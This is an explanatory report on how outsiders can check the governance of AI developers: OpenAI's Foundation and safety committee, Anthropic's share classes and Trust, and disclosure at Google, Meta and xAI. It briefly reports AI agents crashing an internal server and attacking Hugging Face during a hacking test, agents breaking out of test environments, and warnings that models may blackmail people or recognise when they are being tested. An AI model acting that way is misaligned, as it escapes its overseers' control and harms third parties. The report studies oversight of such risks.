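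An outsider can start checking the boards' independence by comparing their published lists of directors. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026 and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. To replace the company's directors, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of at least four of the nine shared directors.

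OpenAI described seven of the Foundation's first eight directors after the restructuring as independent. The exception was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Not For Private Gain uses a stricter test. Before Christiano joined, it counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of two banks that buy OpenAI's services. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't tell how it treats such ties.

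No public document shows what information the committee receives. Under the California memorandum, Kolter may attend every company board meeting and must receive any safety information the board receives. These rights help only if employees give the board that information. In June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a hacking test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed such tests three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed within the week. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone had warned the committee. The two attorneys general can ask, but they don't have to publish the answer.

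The best evidence that the committee is willing to act is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said the company had not resisted. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of the nonprofit "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". But nobody has published the reasons for the two delays, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee held back a dangerous model or waited a few days for a missing test report.

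### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, four of the six directors on the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to dismiss him, and he was out of the post for a few days.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis made the sale unlikely to go through. Altman returned after four days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

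The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't make hundreds of researchers stay. If they had refused to give way, they might have kept all their legal rights over a laboratory with few people left. The 2025 restructuring doesn't remove this weakness, because no attorney general can order engineers to keep working for OpenAI. The new terms would help more in a smaller dispute. If the committee delayed a model's release by two months and the company released it anyway, the Foundation could go to court to enforce its contract.

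The crisis is an imperfect test of how a dispute over safety would go. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded in 2024 that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had caused the dismissal. The directors also gave employees very little explanation. A board that could show its staff specific evidence of danger might keep more of their support.

Outsiders learned the reasons for Altman's dismissal slowly. OpenAI published only a summary of the law firm's findings. In October 2025, almost two years after the dismissal, Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying in a 52-page memo for other directors.

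### What the tax filings show

The Foundation's yearly tax return is public and lists its assets, grants, directors and highest-paid staff. *The New York Times* obtained the return for 2025 and reported on it on 1 December 2026. The article, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), put the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in company shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, and said the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year.

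Those figures were 11 months old when the newspaper published them. A charity that uses the calendar year can extend the deadline for its annual return to mid-November of the following year. Something the Foundation did in January 2026 may therefore not appear in a return until November 2027, which is too late to help anyone judge whether a new model is safe.

The return also omits most of what an outsider would need to judge the Foundation's control. The Foundation has to report whether its board and committees kept minutes, but not what the minutes contain, how many releases its safety committee reviewed, or how much the company spent on safety.

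The mission description in OpenAI's tax return has probably attracted more attention than it deserves. Fortune reported that OpenAI had changed the description six times in nine returns and had removed all references to safety from the 2025 form. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, notes that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, treats the change as removing safety from the mission itself.

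But the form asks only for a brief description. The Foundation's certificate of incorporation defines its legal mission, and the California memorandum keeps that text in force. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the mission includes the safe development and distribution of AI. The shorter description did not change the Foundation's legal purpose, though it is a reason to ask OpenAI why the wording changed.

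### Promises to two attorneys general

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to help. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so Attorney General Jennings represents all of humanity in reviewing its restructuring. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, reviewed the plan for a year, and decided not to object after OpenAI accepted her conditions.

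Bonta obtained similar terms in the California memorandum. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in all. The table shows some of the most important ones.

| Commitment | What outsiders can see | What is known of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Foundation appoints the company's directors | The certificate of incorporation | No sign of a breach |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | The rule, but not the reasons for a decision | Critics doubt it after the Hugging Face attack |
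| The safety committee can halt a release | The power, but not the contract behind it | The committee formally requested two delays |
| Within a year, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Both lists of directors | Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | Nothing, because the agreement is private | In September 2026, no staff were publicly known to work on oversight |
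| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | The report | None by September 2026, about a month before the first was due |
| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission | Nothing, unless OpenAI or the state announces it | No such change is known |

Even the simplest of these promises is somewhat ambiguous. The California text requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano would not count. Delaware's version omits the word, and *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

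Only the California attorney general and the nonprofit can enforce the memorandum; customers, employees and people harmed by a model cannot. Disputes between the two parties go to a court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, and the parties can end it at any time by written agreement. Delaware's attorney general can use her general authority over charities in her state.

If the Foundation decided to give up control of the company, the 21-day notice would give the California attorney general time to study the plan and, if necessary, ask a court to stop it, but he couldn't veto it himself. He could hire experts at the Foundation's expense for this kind of review. The clause that allows this doesn't cover investigations of safety failures, although those might need more technical skill than his office has.

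### What Musk v. OpenAI brought into the open

Musk helped found OpenAI and was an early donor. He sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned the charitable purpose he had funded, and the case went to trial in federal court in California in spring 2026. As of December 2026, the lawsuit had not undone the restructuring, and the Foundation still controlled the company.

Several of OpenAI's directors testified under oath in the case. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took his answer as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the Foundation as the company's supervisor. Taylor was answering a narrower question about research, so his words are weak evidence of how the committee works.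 But Kolter confirmed in his testimony that the nonprofit had hired its first full-time employees only a few months earlier, which supports the concern about staffing.

Court records also revealed business interests that the lists of directors do not show. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the California memorandum. The report card calls such deals self-dealing. The shareholdings alone don't prove that, because OpenAI needs chips and the three men may have stayed out of the decision. An outsider would need the conflict-of-interest policy and the minutes of the meeting that approved the contract to check whether they did.

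Outsiders can't count on another case like this one. Musk had standing as a donor, enough money for years of litigation, and a competing AI company that could gain from damage to OpenAI's reputation. He also had little reason to search for documents that made the Foundation's oversight look good.

### Whether a regulator is enough

Defenders of the structure can point to what the attorneys general have already achieved. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, reports that they rejected OpenAI's first plan, which would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder that made grants. Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, gives them credit for this even though he is a critic of the final deal. OpenAI gave up the plan because the two officials could have challenged it in court. Few companies that promise to put safety before profit have a regulator who could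 take them to court over that promise.

An attorney general can also get information that the public can't. California's office is entitled to see the contract that defines the safety committee's approval right, and senior people from the company must be available to meet with the office every quarter. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that the office is investigating the Hugging Face attack. If the office finds that the company's directors put revenue ahead of safety, it can use the memorandum in court.

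The critics reply that this makes the public depend on two elected officials with many other duties. Nothing about the quarterly meetings is public, and a future attorney general might take less interest in them. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little. She thinks the final terms are stronger than earlier proposals, but worries that the potential profits will sway directors who serve on both boards. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

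The critics' best point is that the public sees neither the safety committee's decisions nor its reasons. Suppose the committee reviewed ten models in a year. OpenAI could truthfully claim that a nonprofit committee with the power to stop any release had reviewed every model, whether the committee had approved all ten immediately or had delayed four and forced major changes to two.

OpenAI could publish the number of reviews, delays and refusals every quarter without revealing anything dangerous about a model. Not For Private Gain calls for the company's first annual report on its mission to cover when and how the committee has used its authority, what staff it has, and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack. The memorandum requires the report to show progress towards the mission but doesn't specify what details it must include, so OpenAI could leave all of this out.

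### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and had not set a date by early December, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that the company aims to list in 2027. OpenAI would have to make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors.

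OpenAI would have to disclose in its prospectus some information that critics now have to ask it for, including the Foundation's exact stake, the voting rights of each class of shares and significant deals between the company and its directors. If the prospectus misstated the Foundation's powers, investors could sue under Section 11. After listing, OpenAI would normally have four business days to announce a director's departure.

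Stock exchanges usually require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt some companies where one owner controls most of the votes for the board. OpenAI might qualify for this exemption because the Foundation appoints every director. The California memorandum would still require an independent majority, but it lets the company's board decide who counts as independent.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. If new shares reduced its stake to 10%, it could still appoint every director as long as it kept its Class N shares and their rights stayed the same. But the company would have many more shareholders who want higher profits. NTV reports that Brockman told employees in early December that most projects should aim to show results within about six months. He also warned that a public company's business figures would face closer scrutiny.

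Shareholders would gain the right to request the company's board minutes under Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law. The safety committee's minutes would be much harder to get, because the committee belongs to the Foundation, which has no shareholders. Shareholders might still see a warning from the committee if it went to the company's board and the directors acted on it. Keeping the committee in the nonprofit also protects it from investors who want a faster release.

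## A trust, founders and public shareholders: Anthropic

*Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026 and that they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Buyers got a stake in the profits but little say over the company. Its seven co-founders control most shareholder votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the directors. The arrangement can be summarized as an independent trust controlling the board majority. Outsiders can test more of that claim than before the listing, because Anthropic had to file many of the documents behind it.

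### Five classes of shares

Anthropic describes its structure as "novel" on the cover of its prospectus. The company has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the co-founders | A single share with 50.1% of general votes | No |
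| T | The Trust | A single share that elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of directors outside Class T. If public investors proposed an outside audit of Anthropic's model tests, Founder LLC could defeat the proposal by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A share supported it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

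The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their share of the profits. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 241 million to 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some stock options, or about 1.7 billion in total. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 16.9 billion. The founders therefore own about 10% of Anthropic, and the ratio of their profit share to their vote share is at most 0.2. The average ratio among the East Asian companies that Fan and Wong studied was 0.85.

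Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Once they do, their stake will be about 2% and the ratio about 0.04, but Founder LLC will keep the same number of votes. The comparison with family companies is limited because an East Asian founder with most of the votes could usually choose the board, while Anthropic's founders can't choose most of their board.

Their actual voting power is somewhat above 50.1% because they can also vote their own Class A shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that two irrevocable agreements let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares owned by charities.

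### How the founders' share works and when it ends

Each founder in the LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can decide. If they can't form a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, while 70% of Class A votes are in favour. The merger would pass, and in this unusual case public investors would have decided the result.

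The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If the majority is counted among the remaining founders, two people could direct 50.1% of the votes when only three are left. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed an earlier press report that described a different test, under which three founders would each have to keep a minimum number of shares.

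Public investors will not gain full control when the Class F share ends, because the Trust's share has no expiry date. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. An investor who wanted new directors would have to win elections in at least two different years.

### Whether the Trust controls the board

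The Trust's power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who advised on the Trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described a plan for the Trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that on 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority. By then the Trust had filled four of the board's seven seats.

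One of those four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), reported that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left the Trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so for at least four months Amodei would have decided most tied votes. The April announcement was true when Anthropic made it, but anyone who relied on it in August would have been wrong about who could win a vote.

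According to the prospectus cover, the Class T directors will be a majority of the board's "authorized" members. That total includes empty seats, so the statement can be true even when they are not a majority of the directors actually serving.

The cover also qualifies the Trust's power, stating that it "generally has the authority" to elect and remove these directors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes one of the Class T seats as "trickier" than the rest. A majority of a seven-member board is four. If the Trust needs someone else's agreement to fill or empty the fourth seat, it controls only three on its own, and the claim that it controls the majority is too strong.

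News reports that give the Trust four of the seven seats, such as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), don't resolve this. The cover alone doesn't show how the board fills the disputed seat or who can dismiss its holder. The binding rules are in the charter and the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as exhibits.

Even four reliable seats would give the trustees only indirect control. In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds the same limit in the powers described in the prospectus. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could:

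1. ask the Class T directors to delay it;
2. remove directors who refused, and elect replacements;
3. hope that the new majority would vote for a delay or dismiss the chief executive.

The trustees can't give the new directors orders, because directors owe their legal duties to the company and its stockholders. The release might also happen before the trustees find replacements.

Bilanz reports that the Trust can block important decisions, but the 2023 article by the Trust's lawyers describes a narrower right to advance notice of certain major actions. loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Notice does not let the trustees veto an action, but it gives them time to lobby or replace their directors.

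Outsiders can check who the trustees are more easily than how they behave. In October 2026, four of the five seats were filled, by the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic has said that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, which protects them from dismissal by the chief executive. But none of the four built a career in AI safety research, and Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body rather than a safety body. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first trustees.

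No public dispute has shown whether the trustees would act against management. Outsiders also can't tell from the trustees' biographies whether Anthropic's staff would promptly report a bad test result to them.

### Who can override the Trust

In their 2023 article, the Trust's lawyers explained that a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. They presented this as a failsafe to protect stockholders if the trustees acted badly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, objected that Anthropic had not published the terms.

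Outsiders could not judge how secure the Trust was without knowing the voting threshold for changing it. Suppose the founders and two large investors held 80% of the relevant votes. They could change the Trust on their own if the threshold were 75%, but other stockholders could block them if it were 90%.

In October 2026, loops found no override in the certificate of incorporation. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's own consent. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

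After reading the public filing, Mowshowitz reported that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them using their Class E shares. Anthropic allots these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock employees have pledged to charity. The Class E shares expire when the founders' Class F share does, and Rijo reports that employees lose them if they go to work for a rival.

This makes it misleading to say that the Trust elects most of the board without adding that this holds as long as the founders and enough employees don't combine against it. Employees are a real obstacle to the founders if they disagree with them. But they depend on the founders for their jobs, and at OpenAI in 2023 nearly all employees sided with the chief executive against the board. Because Class E votes depend on charitable pledges, the employees with the most votes may care less than others about the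 share price, though nobody has seen how they would vote in a crisis.

Even if founders and employees can overrule the Trust, they may not be able to dissolve it. They might be able to reverse a board election, for example, but need a larger majority to end the Trust. Mowshowitz's summary is evidence that some override exists, but it doesn't establish how far that power extends. Anthropic has at least planned for the possibility that the Trust loses its role. According to The Standard, if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

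### What the filing made public

Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, 24 days before trading began. Investors had already put $141 billion into the company by the end of June, while the public could read little more than the certificate of incorporation and Anthropic's own summaries. The table uses Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits to compare what outsiders could read on 7 October, when loops described the structure, with what they could read after the filing.

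| Evidence | 7 October 2026 | After the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Public | Public, with the bylaws |
| Trust agreement | Private | Public, as Exhibit 99.1 |
| Founders' agreement | Private | Public, as Exhibit 99.2 |
| Investors' rights agreement | Private | Public |
| Voting agreement | Private | Not in Rijo's list, though a stockholders' agreement is |
| Prices and revenue targets in supplier contracts | Private | Blacked out |
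| Minutes of the board, the Trust and Founder LLC | Private | Private |

The missing voting agreement matters because the certificate implied that the Trust was a party to it, and loops suggested that it might oblige the Trust to appoint particular directors. Private companies usually end such agreements when they go public, and the stockholders' agreement may have replaced this one. But some of the current directors joined while the voting agreement was in force, so outsiders still can't tell whether the Trust chose them freely.

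The redactions are mostly in commercial contracts. Companies may omit terms from an exhibit if the terms are not material and the company treats them as private. SEC staff can ask to see the full text. These omissions make it harder to judge the commercial pressure on the board, but they don't hide the Trust's legal powers.

Anyone checking the structure can now read the rules but not the record of how people used them. For example, the trust agreement can show that trustees may remove a director, but only minutes or testimony could show that they considered doing so after a failed safety test and decided against it.

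### What listing adds

A listed company must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones in between. Anthropic's audited figures will cover its spending on computers and staff, but not measures such as the 6% of research computing it attributed to safety work. A newly listed company's auditor generally doesn't have to report on financial controls until the company's second annual report.

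Anthropic now has to announce a director's departure within four business days, which would make another vacancy like Kreps's easier to notice. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must also describe the disagreement, so the public could learn why a Class T director quit over the release of a model.

An SEC rule adopted in 2023 also requires a listed company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers harm to the company's own systems and information. Anthropic would probably have to report the theft of Claude's files, but the rule might not apply if a Claude agent broke into a hospital's computers, even though the public would have more reason to worry about the break-in.

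Section 11 now covers the description of the Trust's powers in Anthropic's prospectus, but it did not cover the explanation of the Trust that the company gave on its website in 2023.

### What controlled-company status removes

Nasdaq usually requires that independent directors make up a majority of the board and be in charge of executive pay and board nominations. It exempts controlled companies, in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report, says that Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect most of the board.

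The Trust is supposed to be a check on management, but its power exempts the company from another check. Anthropic uses this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and governance committee. She is also a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, and on the committee she helps oversee a system that is partly meant to restrain her.

Even with the exemption, the audit committee must consist of independent directors, and the company must disclose that it relies on controlled-company status. Anthropic has also created a safety and risk committee, which Nasdaq doesn't require. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both Trust appointees. Outsiders can see who serves on the committee but not what it has reviewed or refused.

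### Who can sue over the public benefit

Anthropic's listing sharply reduced the stake that investors need to sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. When the company was private, they needed 2% of its shares, worth $19.3 billion at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Even a co-founder, with about 1.4% of the company, would have had to join with other shareholders to sue.

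Now they need only $2 million worth, because that is less than 2%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported before the listing, the two thresholds compare as follows:

2% × $1.5 trillion = $30 billion

$2 million / $83 per share ≈ 24,100 shares

Investors therefore need about 1/15,000 of what the percentage alone would require. A small pension fund or 200 people with $10,000 each could afford that.

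They would still find it hard to win, because the statute protects informed and disinterested decisions. But the lower threshold lets more people sue, and they might obtain documents through the lawsuit.

### Whether the risk factors inform anyone

A prospectus must describe the main risks of buying the shares. Anthropic's warnings include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted by Lichtenberg). A *Wall Street Journal* account, reproduced by Mowshowitz, mentions cyberattacks and possible blackmail by models that people no longer control. The company also acknowledges that models can be aware that they are being tested, which limits how well it can assess their safety.

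That acknowledgement gives readers a reason to put less weight on Anthropic's system cards. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests but recognises 300 of them as tests. Only the other 700 are straightforward evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't expect a test. To use the warning, a reader needs to know how many tests a particular model recognised, which a general risk factor doesn't include.

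Such warnings also protect the company, because an investor will struggle to claim that Anthropic hid a danger described in the prospectus. Lawyers therefore have a reason to list every risk they can think of, which makes the important ones harder to find.

Research on ordinary companies suggests that risk-factor disclosures still carry some information. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (John Campbell and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them and that investors responded. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu, 2016) found a stronger market response when companies included details such as names, dates and amounts. Both papers are about risks to investors, and neither measures whether anyone learned about dangers to the public.

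Specificity is a useful test here too. Any AI developer could warn that its models may behave unexpectedly, but a statement of how many times a particular model failed a particular test would apply to only one company, and someone could show it to be wrong.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and understates both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also finds that the company commits to embedded evaluators on its own, but makes other steps to slow AI development depend on the rest of the industry. The prospectus is informative here because it separates what Anthropic promises to do from what its chief executive has urged everyone to do, and the company can be sued over its contents.

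Other statements are too vague to check. Anthropic warns that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Investors may read that as a threat to profits and the public may read it as a promise of caution, but no future conduct would contradict it, because the warning is only that this "could" happen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes an early copy in which the company praises its "low-ego, truth-seeking environment", which a court would very likely treat as puffery.

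Overall, the safety warnings do more to protect Anthropic than to inform outsiders. The main exceptions are warnings in which the company admits a limit in its own evidence, because readers can use them to judge its other claims.

### The case for the structure and the case against it

Directors of a public benefit corporation may put the public ahead of profit, but only stockholders can elect or remove them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* treats this as a weakness and presents the Trust as a way to make directors answer to people without a financial interest in the result. The founders' share adds protection against a hostile buyer or investors who want faster growth. In the copy that Reuters saw, the company described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

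The structure also spreads power more widely than in many founder-controlled companies. Dario Amodei has one of seven votes in the LLC, and the founders can't elect a majority of the board on their own. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that stability was a main aim, but she thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic.

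Unequal voting rights have not generally deterred investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those that listed with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. This suggests that founder control need not harm shareholders, but a company can earn high returns while taking risks with other people's safety.

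Critics worry about who can restrain the founders. A business ethics professor, in *What should I say publicly about accountability*, calls the Trust the best mechanism left for holding founders to their stated mission, but fears that founder control may in effect outweigh it after the listing. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts. The override strengthens this criticism because the people whose decisions the Trust is meant to check can use it.

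Contracts limit the Trust as well. According to the *Journal* account, Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of them. If a Trust-elected majority withheld a profitable model for a year, Anthropic would still have to pay those bills. Amazon and Google have no general voting rights, but Anthropic owes each of them about $110 billion.

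The critics are right that the Trust is weakest when the founders and employees agree. If they were divided, the Trust could have considerable influence, since the founders would lack the votes to overrule it and a board majority could delay a release or replace the chief executive. But a model that was expected to be very profitable and worried only outsiders might unite everyone inside the company. The trustees' decision would then stand only if the founders and employees chose not to overrule it.

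## AI developers inside larger companies and outside the United States

Anthropic's public filings cover a single business, developing and selling AI models. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI belong to groups that earn most of their money from other businesses, such as advertising or satellite internet, so the groups' filings can contain little about them. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Mistral follow the disclosure rules of mainland China, Hong Kong or France.

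### How a large group can hide a developer

Suppose an AI developer has yearly sales of $4 billion and is worth $50 billion. Its new model fails a safety test, and fixing it takes six months. The delay costs $1 billion in sales and cuts the developer's value by a fifth, or $10 billion. If the developer were a separate listed company, investors would want to know.

Now suppose the developer belongs to a group with $400 billion in sales and a market value of $2.5 trillion. The lost sales are 0.25% of the group's total, and the fall in value is 0.4%, less than a large company's shares often move on an ordinary day. The model is just as dangerous, but the test result may no longer be material.

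Accountants often start by treating an error of less than 5% of profit as immaterial. For a company that earns $100 billion, the threshold is $5 billion. In 1999, SEC staff warned that a smaller error can still be material, for example if it concerns a part of the business that the company has presented as important. A company that tells investors AI is its future therefore can't rely on percentages alone. But investors who sued under Rule 10b-5 would have to prove a loss, and they would struggle to distinguish a 0.4% fall in the share price from normal trading.

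The group may not have to publish the developer's results either. It generally has to report a business line separately only if that line makes up at least 10% of the group's sales, profits or losses, or assets. This developer makes up 1% of sales, so it would meet the threshold only if its losses or its data centres were large enough.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Alphabet's annual report for 2024 gives separate results for Google Services, Google Cloud and a group of smaller ventures called Other Bets. It puts the cost of developing its general AI models in a separate category, "Alphabet-level activities", which also includes items such as some legal fines and settlements. If the total for that category rises, an outsider can't tell from the total alone whether Alphabet did more research or paid a bigger fine.

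A second source is the yearly accounts that British law requires DeepMind's main UK company to file, which anyone can download free from the companies register. But the company's revenue comes from other Alphabet companies, so its results depend on what the group decides to pay it. In 2020, its revenue roughly tripled to £826 million, and it went from a £477 million loss the year before to a £44 million profit. The accounts also leave out researchers employed by other Alphabet companies, including many in California who joined Google DeepMind when it absorbed the Google Brain team in 2023.

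Neither set of financial accounts has to describe a model's safety tests. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that Google was late in releasing a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly promised such documents. According to Hindustan Times, Google and Meta both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken out of test environments. If an escape costs a company this large little money, the company may never have to mention it in its financial reports.

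Outsiders also have difficulty finding out who at Google could stop a release. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. DeepMind later negotiated with Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade developers, still found it unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

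Because of how Meta divides its business into segments for financial reporting, outsiders can follow its spending on headsets much more closely than its spending on AI. For 2024, Meta reported a $17.7 billion operating loss at Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. It gave no similar figure for its AI research, most of whose costs fall within the segment that contains Facebook and Instagram.

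Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, has about 61% of the votes but about 13% of the shares. If he opposes a shareholder proposal for an outside safety audit, it can win at most about 39% of the vote. A result of 20% would mean that just over half of the other votes were in favour. At Alphabet, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes.

### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada. It had given up that status by May 2024, but the change got little attention until CNBC reported it in August 2025. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and listed on Nasdaq in June.

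SpaceX's listing gave outsiders financial information that xAI had not had to publish before. Because Elon Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) restates the group's past accounts to include xAI and the social network X. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), the group lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, and its AI unit had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. That is about 18% of the group's average quarterly revenue in 2025, so the unit's finances are much more visible than Google DeepMind's. But the unit also includes X, and its revenue figure doesn't separate X's advertising revenue from AI sales.

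The prospectus describes AI safety partly as a legal risk. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that the filing lists the EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York as risks for xAI. The Jerusalem Post reports that the risk factors in a pre-listing filing mention an Irish data protection inquiry that began in February, and that xAI had faced scrutiny worldwide over sexualised images. Such a warning is specific enough to check, and investors can learn from it which regulators might act, but not how often xAI's chatbot, Grok, produces the images or whether its safeguards have improved.

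SpaceX devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus (14%) to risks, compared with 31% at Anthropic. The gap in warnings about AI is probably wider, because SpaceX also had to cover rockets and satellites. Still, page count is a poor measure of how much a reader can learn from those pages.

Public investors have little power over SpaceX. Its Class A shares carry one vote each, while its Class B shares carry ten and elect a majority of the board. Musk had about 85% of the votes before the offering, and he can be removed as chief executive only by a vote of Class B shareholders, which he controls.

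SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas lets companies require a minimum stake for lawsuits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, like the one against Boeing's directors, and SpaceX requires 3%. At the $1.75 trillion valuation that Axios reported before the listing, investors would need:

3% × $1.75 trillion = $52.5 billion

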